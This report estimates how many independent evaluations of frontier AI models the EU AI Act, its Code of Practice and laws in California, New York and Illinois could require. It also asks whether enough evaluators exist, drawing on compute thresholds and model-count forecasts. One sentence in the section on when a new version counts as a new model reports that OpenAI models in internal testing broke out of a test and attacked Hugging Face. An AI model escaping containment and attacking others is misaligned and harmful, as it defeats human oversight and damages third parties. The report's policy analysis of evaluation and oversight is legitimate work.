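# How many external evaluations of frontier AI models EU and US rules could require, and whether enough evaluators exist

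## What counts as an external evaluation, and how demand is counted

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Rules in the European Union and three US states require, or will soon require, the companies that build them to assess whether a model could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone produce a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack. The rules also refer to testing or auditing by organisations independent of the developer. Depending on the rule, a developer must obtain this outside work, has promised to obtain it, or only has to report whether any took place. It is therefore unclear how much work the rules could generate in a year, and whether enough qualified evaluators exist to do it.

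*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it trails the state of the art by no more than a year on a broad set of benchmarks, so a model leaves the category once it falls further behind. The laws instead rely mainly on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in the US states, and a model that exceeds it remains above it even after newer models overtake it.

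### What outside evaluators do

An external evaluation is a test of a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards by an organisation independent of the developer. The developer gives that organisation access before release so that it can test the model and report back while there is still time to make changes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes several uses for these evaluations. Evaluators may re-run the developer's own tests to check the results, or apply their own methods, including trying to get round the safeguards as an attacker would. They may also supply expertise the developer lacks, particularly in highly specialised or classified fields.

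Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do this kind of testing. According to Brundage and colleagues, they found safety problems that the developers then dealt with before release. Under California's SB 53 (enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the test does not itself trigger the duty to publish a report on the model.

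After a release, an evaluator can test the product as customers get it and test it again when the developer changes it. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most assessments were done only once, and companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders access to test them again. Most evaluators had no more access than any customer.

### Evaluations, audits and security reviews

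An external evaluation examines a model, while an external audit checks whether the developer follows its own safety rules or a standard. An auditor may rely on documents and interviews without running any new tests. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, carried out an early audit when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

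A security review concerns break-ins, theft and tampering. The standard example is a penetration test, in which a company has specialists try to break into its systems and explain how they got in. The test may show whether someone could steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it doesn't show whether the model could help design a pathogen.

Writers on the subject do not distinguish between these terms. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for the study of organisations as well as models, and they include information security in what an audit should cover. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, describes a developer framework that requires security reviews, called "independent security audits", of the controls around highly capable models.

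The narrower meanings are useful because the amount of work in each depends on different things. The number of model tests grows with the number of new models and types of risk, while the number of annual audits grows with the number of companies, so a developer that releases ten models in a year still needs only one audit. Tests and audits also require different expertise. A biologist who can judge a model's advice on handling viruses may not know how to check a company's internal decision records.

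Some third-party assessments are hard to classify. The Frontier Model Forum includes a "holistic review", in which an outsider reads the developer's evidence and judges whether it supports the safety conclusion. The outsider doesn't test the model, so a strict count of evaluations excludes the review. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025, also seems to support excluding it. Developers that sign the Code are to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. But the Code's recitals describe model evaluations loosely, as a range of methods for assessing risk, and the EU's AI Office, which receives the signatories' reports, might accept more than tests.

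### Required, committed and disclosed demand

Required demand means the evaluations or audits that a law compels. Committed demand covers those that a developer has bound itself to obtain. Disclosed demand covers those that a developer has to report only if they took place, so it can be zero without anyone breaking the law.

| Rule | What it provides for | Kind of demand | What the number depends on |
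|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of systemic-risk models (general-purpose models under the Act's stricter duties) must evaluate them, internally or externally | Evaluation required, but no routine duty to use outsiders | Models |
| Code of Practice | Signatories bring in independent external evaluators, with exemptions | Committed | Models and types of risk |
| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers describe their use of third parties and report how far evaluators took part | Disclosed | New or substantially modified models, if the developer uses evaluators at all |
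| RAISE Act (New York) | Nearly the same as SB 53, from January 2027 | Disclosed | As for SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | An annual independent audit from January 2028, plus frameworks and reports similar to California's | Audits required; evaluations disclosed | Companies for audits; models for evaluations |

The AI Act is binding, but it creates no routine demand for external evaluators. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the Act requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them choose between internal and external evaluation. Evaluations that the European Commission orders itself are a separate source of demand, and a developer's release schedule is a poor guide to how many of those there will be.

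The Act requires model evaluations, and the Code adds external evaluators. The Code's evaluations belong under committed demand because providers are free to show compliance with the Act by other methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. They could arguably be called required, since CSIS describes the Code as mandating third-party evaluations and a signatory that ignored the passage could hardly cite the Code as proof of compliance. However, a developer that never signs must still evaluate its models but need not use outside evaluators, so a count that treated the Code as law would assign external evaluations to companies that never agreed to them.

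California and New York only require developers to disclose their use of third-party evaluators. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer (broadly, one that trains models above 10^26 FLOP and has annual revenue above 500 million dollars) must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to using third parties. Its report on each new model must summarise how far third-party evaluators took part. The bill print of New York's amended law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains nearly identical clauses. CSIS reads both laws as leaving the use of third parties optional, so a developer that used none can simply say so in its report.

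Disclosed and committed demand overlap slightly, though, because SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework promises outside testing, the developer must carry it out, at least until it revises the promise and publishes the new version with a justification, which the law gives it 30 days to do. New York's rules could also change, because a further bill in the State Senate provides for third-party verifiers.

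Illinois's SB 315 is harder to classify. CSIS's comparison of rules on third-party evaluation lists it as a hard obligation. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes an annual compliance audit by an independent third party, which has no counterpart in California or New York. Because this is an audit of a company, adding it to a total of model evaluations would mix two kinds of work. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists frameworks that address third-party evaluations and reports before new models are released, so Illinois has a double entry in the table.

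### The counting formula

For rules that concern models, one multiplication gives the yearly number of external evaluations:

evaluations a year = models needing assessment × share not exempt × types of risk × outside organisations per risk

Suppose that 3 models need assessment in a year, none is exempt, and each is tested for 4 types of risk, with 1 outside organisation per type. That makes 3 × 1 × 4 × 1 = 12 evaluations. The 4 types are those the Code singles out, as listed in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

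The share not exempt is a share of model-and-risk pairs, because a model may be exempt for one risk and not for another. The example has 12 such pairs, so if 3 were exempt, the share would be 0.75 and the answer would be 9. The last factor is the average number of organisations per remaining pair. With these definitions, the product is exact even if three biology teams evaluate one model and only one evaluates another.

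According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code lets signatories go without outside evaluators if a model is already proven comparably safe, or if they cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Subtracting the second kind of exemption from demand would hide a shortage of evaluators. If evaluators had time for only 8 of the 12 evaluations, developers could treat the other 4 as exempt, and measured demand would fall to 8, matching capacity. A demand estimate meant for comparison with capacity should therefore exclude models exempted as comparably safe but include those exempted because no evaluator could be secured.

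The formula's unit is one organisation testing one model for one type of risk. People who describe outside testing often use a different unit, such as a contract or a published report. If one firm tests a model for all four risks under one contract, that is one evaluation by contract but four by the formula. If four firms test for one risk each under separate contracts, both methods give four. Either unit is defensible, but comparing demand in one unit with capacity in the other could give a result that is wrong by a factor of four.

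"Release" is also ambiguous, because several models can come out together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the hypothetical example of Anthropic releasing three related models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, together. If all three needed outside testing for all four risks, the release would require 12 evaluations. If the developer could show that Opus was safe, and that the other two qualified as "similarly safe or safer models" under the Code, the number would fall to 4.

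These counts don't measure effort. A few days of questions through the public interface and a two-month study with access to the model's internals each count as one evaluation, so comparing demand with evaluators' capacity also requires an estimate of working days per evaluation.

Published counts of models usually give the number above some threshold on a given date, which is a stock. The formula needs a yearly flow, the number of models that reach a point during the year when a rule calls for assessment. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits signatories to a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market and again under certain later conditions, though they need not repeat the parts that are still appropriate. SB 53 requires its report for new and substantially modified models.

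In an invented example, 20 models are on the market in January. During the year, developers release 5 more, substantially change 2 of the old ones and withdraw none. The stock in December is 25, and the flow of new or substantially changed models is 7. With four risks, one organisation per risk and no exemptions, the flow gives 28 evaluations, whereas multiplying the stock would give 100. Using the stock can also give too low a number, because a model that its developer overhauls three times in a year may need three assessments but adds only one to the stock. Brundage and colleagues want reviews after every major change, along with continuous monitoring. The closer practice came to that, the further the flow would exceed the number of new models. Annual audits are simpler to count because, if every covered company needs one a year, the yearly flow equals the number of covered companies.

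Adding up the evaluations under each rule counts the same work several times. California and New York both let developers make these disclosures in a system card, the document they already publish with a new model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. A developer can write up one outside test once and use it in both states, and can also cite it in its Model Report, the document in which a signatory reports a model's risks, tests and safeguards to the AI Office. The 12 evaluations in the example still count as 12, even if all of them appear under all three rules.

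The overlap is incomplete because the risks differ. Catastrophic risk in SB 53 covers mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control, but it has no counterpart to harmful manipulation. On a rough matching, 9 of the 12 evaluations would also be useful in California and 3 would be useful only in the EU. An Illinois audit comes on top of all 12, because someone has to examine the company. The auditor may well read the evaluators' results, though, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers use the time before the law applies to work out how to integrate their Illinois compliance programmes with those for California and New York.

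## How many developers and models the thresholds cover

The first factor in the counting formula is the number of models that need assessment in a year. In the EU, that number depends on a computation threshold that dates from 2023 and on how strictly the European Commission applies it. The US states' tests are harder to meet, so they cover fewer models and companies.

### The EU presumption

The AI Act applies its stricter duties to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

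The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer can contest the presumption. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training starts. In the notification, it can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The developer carries the burden of proof, planned safeguards don't help its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer should have a better case for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 5 × 10^26.

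The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which follows the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25. The amending law that took effect that day delayed the rules for many high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

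The threshold could still change. The Commission's research arm published studies in October 2025 that dealt partly with compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

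### The US tests and the developers that meet them

Under California's SB 53, a company counts as a large frontier developer only if it meets both the 10^26 FLOP compute test and the 500 million dollar revenue test. A small laboratory that trained one enormous model would therefore not count, nor would a large bank that trained only small models. Later re-training counts towards the compute total, as noted in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. A model first trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would cross the threshold if its developer used another 3 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the revenue test. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use broadly the same two tests.

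Developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates it from hardware, model size, cost or benchmark scores. Its list of publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025. The entries divide by developer as follows.

| Developer | Models on the list | Largest published estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
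| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, then still in training) |
| Zhipu | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 (Inflection-2) |
| ByteDance, Nvidia, Huawei, Aramco | 1 each | 1.1 to 2.5 × 10^25 |

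These figures are rough. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For several newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, Epoch AI gives no figure and says only that they are probably above the threshold. It names another 22 models that might be above it.

On these estimates, 12 developers have trained at least one model above the EU threshold, though the Act applies only to models offered in the EU. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed the US threshold. More models should exceed it by now, because the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). At that rate, an OpenAI flagship trained a year after GPT-4.5 would have taken about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP (calculated). OpenAI, Google,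 Anthropic, Meta and xAI therefore plausibly meet both the computation and revenue tests in the US rules today. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and ByteDance easily meet the revenue test but may not have trained a large enough model. Mistral's largest model on the list used about a fifth of the computation set by the US threshold. The US state rules would therefore cover about five companies, or perhaps ten if the doubtful cases qualify, though no regulator has confirmed any of them.

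The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also drafted it on the assumption that "about 5-15 providers" would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they repeatedly told the AI Office this. They also warn that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the state of the art, and ask the Commission to raise it, make it easier to contest, or announce that it will enforce the duties only at the frontier.

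The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list fit the chairs' range of 5 to 15, but the Commission may be looking at more. In August 2026 it confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information, the first of them about systemic risk. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission has not published the full list, and a company can receive a request without having a systemic-risk model. If half of the recipients do have one, the number of providers is already at or above the top of that range.

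### Forecasts of the number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold up to 2028. They start with the total computation available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4-fold growth, from a detailed forecast of chip supply and use, and the 6.3-fold growth in training computation from 2017 to 2023. They give the first figure three times the weight of the second. They then assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

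The next step is to divide the training computation among models of different sizes. In past data, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest training run took roughly 90% of the computation, models in the next tenfold range down took about 9%, and so on. Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern continues and that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's total. They fill each size group with randomly drawn models until its computation is used up, count the models above each threshold, and repeat the procedure 1,000 times.

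The forecast puts the cumulative number of models above 10^25 FLOP at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and the number above 10^26 FLOP at between 45 and 148, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% intervals.

The formula uses the number of new models each year. In the first two rows below, that number is each year's total subtracted from the next year's. The third row is a separate forecast by Kumar and Manning, which already counts only new models.

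| New models in the year, median (range) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP (calculated) | 22 (14–37) | 32 (19–55) | 40 (25–82) | 48 (27–105) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP (calculated) | 7 (3–11) | 17 (9–27) | 23 (15–43) | 34 (18–67) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The ranges in the calculated rows are differences between successive low forecasts and between successive high forecasts, so they are rough guides, not true 90% intervals. Even so, the 2028 median of 48 is less than a third of the cumulative total of 165.

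The third row is nearly flat because its threshold moves with the largest training run. Suppose the largest run uses 20% of the year's training computation, and all models within a factor of ten of it, including the largest, together use 90% and average 30% of the largest run's computation. There would then be 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3) = 15 such models, whatever the year's total. The count changes only if computation becomes more or less concentrated among developers. A fixed threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep getting larger.

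Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the real counts fell inside their intervals. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023. They also predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, against 24 in Epoch AI's data, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to match the recorded figure. For models near the frontier, the real counts in the four test years were 7, 19, 16 and 11, while the method's medians were 12, 9, 9 and 9, too low in every year but the first.

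The forecast also differs from the number of models with legal duties because it includes models offered only outside the EU, such as some Chinese ones, and leaves out companies that modify someone else's model. Kumar and Manning were unsure in April 2025 whether video generators would count as general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines three months later suggest that many will, since a model counts if it can turn text into images or video and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, unless its range of tasks is exceptionally narrow.

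In May 2025, Epoch AI projected around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious scenario, in which investment levels off, gives about 10 and 61, while its aggressive one gives about 80 and 528. These totals are also cumulative. The median projection rises from about 10 models at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later, which implies about 20 new models in 2026 (calculated), close to the 17 derived from Kumar and Manning. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources, because both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models. Both are likely to miss some less prominent models, and to miss more of them as a threshold falls further behind the frontier.

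### When a new version is a new model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. Anything the same developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. *EU Commission* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Orrick, interprets this to mean that a developer's own later version is never a new model.

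Product names are therefore a poor guide to the number of models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its reasoning model R1 by further training V3. Epoch AI counts the two as one model, and the guidelines apparently would too. A fresh pre-training run produces a new model, even if the developer keeps the old family name. The guidelines mention distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, among the techniques that make it difficult to decide what belongs to a single model. A small model distilled from a large one could count as part of the large one or as a separate model.

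Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure and the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. When a modification to a systemic-risk model exceeds the limit, the Commission presumes that the modified model is also a systemic-risk model. The Commission believed in 2025 that few modifications would be large enough, so modified models add little to the yearly count for now.

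A new version still needs to be assessed even if it is treated as the same model. Under the guidelines, developers should assess each model throughout its life, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. The number of pre-training runs is therefore the minimum number of assessments, and the number of named releases is roughly the maximum, since many releases change too little to need much new testing.

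The EU count mostly excludes models that a developer keeps to itself, because the Act's definition leaves out models used for research and development before they reach the market. Huxiu calls this a structural gap, because the OpenAI models that broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 were in internal testing. However, the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

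### How releases cluster

Epoch AI's data contained 4 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 and 24 at the end of 2024, an increase of 20 (calculated). In April 2025, Epoch AI announced that 6 more had come out in the previous two months (noted in Kumar and Manning's references) and that the total had reached 30. If the two counts are comparable, all the models added in 2025 up to mid-April came out in those two months. xAI's Grok-3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out within two weeks of one another in February.

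Six models in two months is a rate of 36 a year, nearly twice the pace of 2024. At four external evaluations per model, those six would have needed 24 evaluations, most of them before release and therefore at about the same time. An annual average therefore understates how many evaluators are needed in the busiest weeks.

Releases are also concentrated in a few companies, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounting for 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. OpenAI released eight of them in a little over two years, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about three and a half a year. None of the other nine developers has more than two entries. The list runs only to mid-2025, so it doesn't cover the pace of releases in 2026, and it deliberately leaves out later versions built on the same training run.

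### Low, central and high yearly inputs

| Case | Yearly input | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 models | Five developers with one new model each |
| Central | 15 models | New models within a factor of ten of the largest training run |
| High | 60 releases | Fifteen providers with four releases each |

The low case uses the bottom of the chairs' range and assumes that later versions need no new outside testing. It is close to 6, the lower end of Kumar and Manning's forecast for the number of models near the frontier in 2026. Epoch AI's cautious scenario has only 3 such models a year.

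The central case uses Kumar and Manning's median of 15 models. Epoch AI's median scenario is lower, with 11 models near the largest run in 2030, but Kumar and Manning's method tended to undercount in its own test years, so 15 remains a reasonable middle figure. It assumes that the Commission will confine the duties to models near the frontier, either by raising the threshold or by accepting developers' arguments that older or smaller models don't belong in that group. Applied literally, the current 10^25 threshold would cover more models, about 32 new ones in 2026 and 40 in 2027. Chinese developers made 4 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and removing the same share would leave about 28 and 35 (calculated). The central case therefore needs a variant of about 30 models that applies while the threshold stays at 10^25 and the Commission grants few exceptions.

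The high case counts releases, so it includes new versions of old models. Four a year is about right for OpenAI, based on its releases up to mid-2025, but far too many for a developer that has made only two large models. If three developers made four releases each and the other twelve made one each, the total would be 24 (calculated). The high case of 60 is best used as a stress test. It could become realistic if developers update their models more often and the AI Office wants new outside testing each time, or if many of the 30-odd companies that received its requests have systemic-risk models.

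None of the three figures includes older models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. All 33 models on Epoch AI's list date from around August 2025 or earlier. Developers will have withdrawn some of them by the deadline and may argue that some are no more dangerous than models already assessed, but any others would add to the number of new models in 2027.

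## The EU Code of Practice and its requirement for independent evaluators

The AI Act lets developers use their own staff to evaluate the models it covers. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and give them adequate cybersecurity. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act comes closest to mentioning outside evaluators in its preamble, where the European Commission's *Recital 114* refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate.

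The Code takes that choice away from its signatories. Its first draft called for independent expert testing before deployment, which, as The Decoder pointed out, the Act did not require. Under that draft, the AI Office could have been one of the testers, and the work could have included a review of the developer's own evidence. The final requirement is in Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full. In addition to their internal evaluations, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators assess the model, unless one of two exemptions applies. The appendix no longer mentions a review of evidence, which is a reason to count only tests.

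This commitment may not last. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. If that standard left out external evaluators, providers could follow it instead of the Code and stop using them. Signatories can also withdraw from the Code at any time, according to the European Commission. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can then decide whether to sign the new version.

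### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules.

Most of the 21 companies add nothing to the number of evaluations, because they are not known to have a systemic-risk model and the safety chapter is optional for such companies. Of the 12 developers with a model above 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's list, only five have signed the chapter: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Those five made 23 of the 33 models on the list, or about 70% (calculated). The other seven (Meta, Zhipu, Inflection, ByteDance, Nvidia, Huawei and Aramco) made the remaining ten. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed it either.

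Meta publicly refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). The requirement for external evaluators is a clear example of something the Code adds to the Act, though Kaplan may not have had it in mind.

A developer that doesn't sign the Code must show the European Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". The Commission expects it to report its measures and explain why they are enough, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. A developer that used no outside evaluators would have to list that as a gap and argue that something else makes up for it. It might decide that hiring an evaluator is easier than making that argument, but it isn't required to hire one. Non-signatories can also expect more requests from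 the Commission for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office will know less about their methods.

### When a signatory needs an evaluation

The requirement for outside evaluators applies during what the Code calls the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process. In this process, the signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at checkpoints they choose, such as a certain amount of training computation. These tests don't require outside evaluators.

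The table shows what Measures 1.2 and 7.6 require at each point, in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

| Event | What the signatory must do | New external evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checkpoint | Lighter tests, which can be automated | None |
| A new model is about to go on the market | Full assessment and Model Report | Yes, for each risk, unless exempt |
| A material change to a model is about to go on the market | Full assessment and updated Model Report before the change goes out | Where earlier tests no longer hold |
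| A serious incident, or evidence that earlier tests were inaccurate, undermines the case for the model's safety | The same, within a reasonable time | Where earlier tests no longer hold |
| Six months have passed since the last report on one of the developer's most capable models | Full assessment and updated Model Report | Where earlier tests no longer hold, so possibly none |

Material changes include further training, new tools, and more computation for each answer. The Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later versions of a model as the same model, so many product launches will count as material changes rather than new models.

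A new version may still need little external evaluation, because signatories don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". If a developer lets a released model run code on other computers, for example, the earlier cyber test no longer applies and the loss-of-control test may not either, but the biological weapons test could still apply. The developer would then need one or two new external evaluations instead of four. It first decides for itself which old tests still apply, and it has an interest in concluding that they do, but the AI Office sees the updated report and can object.

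The six-monthly update has exceptions too. A signatory can skip it if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every risk identified. Developers that release models quickly will need fewer updates. At OpenAI's pace up to mid-2025, about three and a half large models a year, a new one would appear roughly every 15 weeks (calculated), so another model could surpass many of them before their first update was due. A developer that keeps one flagship on sale for two years and improves it steadily would have to produce an update every six months.

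A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may submit its full Model Report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version at once. Even the interim version must explain whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to release the model. The assessment must still come before release.

### Four risks and at least one evaluator for each

Signatories must always assess four specified risks:

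- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

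Four systemic risks per model is the minimum, because signatories must also look for others. The Code's examples include major accidents and the concentration of power. If each of 15 models had a fifth risk that needed outside testing, the yearly number of external evaluations would be 75 instead of 60 (calculated).

The Code doesn't specify how many outside organisations each risk needs. Appendix 3.5 refers to "evaluators" in the plural, whereas Measure 7.4, which covers what goes into the Model Report, requires the signatory to explain its choice if "at least one" took part. A developer might argue from Measure 7.4 that one evaluator, testing for one risk, is enough for the whole model, which would cut the central estimate from 60 to 15 (calculated). That argument is weak because Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluation "with regards to the systemic risk", and the evaluations are part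 of an analysis that signatories carry out separately for every risk. One organisation per risk is therefore a sensible minimum.

This estimate could easily be too low for the weapons category, which the Code treats as a single risk although it spans several sciences. If one organisation tested for biological harm, another for chemical harm and a third for nuclear and radiological harm, each model would need six evaluations, and fifteen models would need 90 (calculated).

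### Who qualifies, and how long the work takes

An external evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk being evaluated and experience of testing models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any trade secrets it needs to see. Appendix 3.4 gives examples of qualifying backgrounds for evaluation teams in general, such as a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. These examples are only indicative, so a strong team without a PhD could qualify.

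Independence may be harder to establish. The Code's definition rules out any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A subsidiary fails that test, but a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer's contracts is a borderline case. The AI Office held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (European Commission). The more strictly the Office interprets independence, the fewer organisations will qualify, and the more often developers will be able to claim they couldn't find one.

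Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing resources. Where appropriate, this access includes the model's internal workings, its written reasoning, and a version with few or no safeguards. Anyone who might be able to read or alter an unreleased model's weights may also need a background check, which takes time to arrange.

The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, including time to design or adapt the tests, run them and analyse the results. This is a guide, not a fixed minimum, and it measures elapsed time, so the work could occupy one person or ten. Four organisations working in parallel could cover all four risks in 20 business days (about four weeks), while a single team taking the risks one after another would need 80 (about 16 weeks; both totals are calculated). Few developers would hold back a finished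 model for that long, so the guideline gives them a reason to use several teams at once.

### The exemption for similarly safe or safer models

Signatories don't need an outside evaluator for a given risk if the model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a reference model must either have gone on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The signatory must also know the reference model thoroughly and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

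The new model then has to pass three tests:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of ability relevant to the risk. Minor increases don't count if they add no material risk.
3. The signatory knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

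A new flagship model will rarely qualify for the exemption, because developers release flagships to improve general ability, and the second test covers general ability whichever risk is being assessed. Even if a flagship is no better at biology than its predecessor, a large gain in coding and reasoning could rule out the exemption for biological weapons. The exemption is more useful for a minor new version, or for a smaller, cheaper model released alongside the flagship.

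It is of limited use to companies behind the frontier. A developer whose new model is a year behind the leaders can't compare that model with a rival's stronger one unless it has enough information about the rival's model, including access to the weights, to have assessed it itself. Among closed models, effectively only the developer's own meet that condition. If each new model is the best the company has made, each will normally need external evaluation, however far it trails the leaders. There would be many more such cases if the Commission applied the 10^25 threshold literally.

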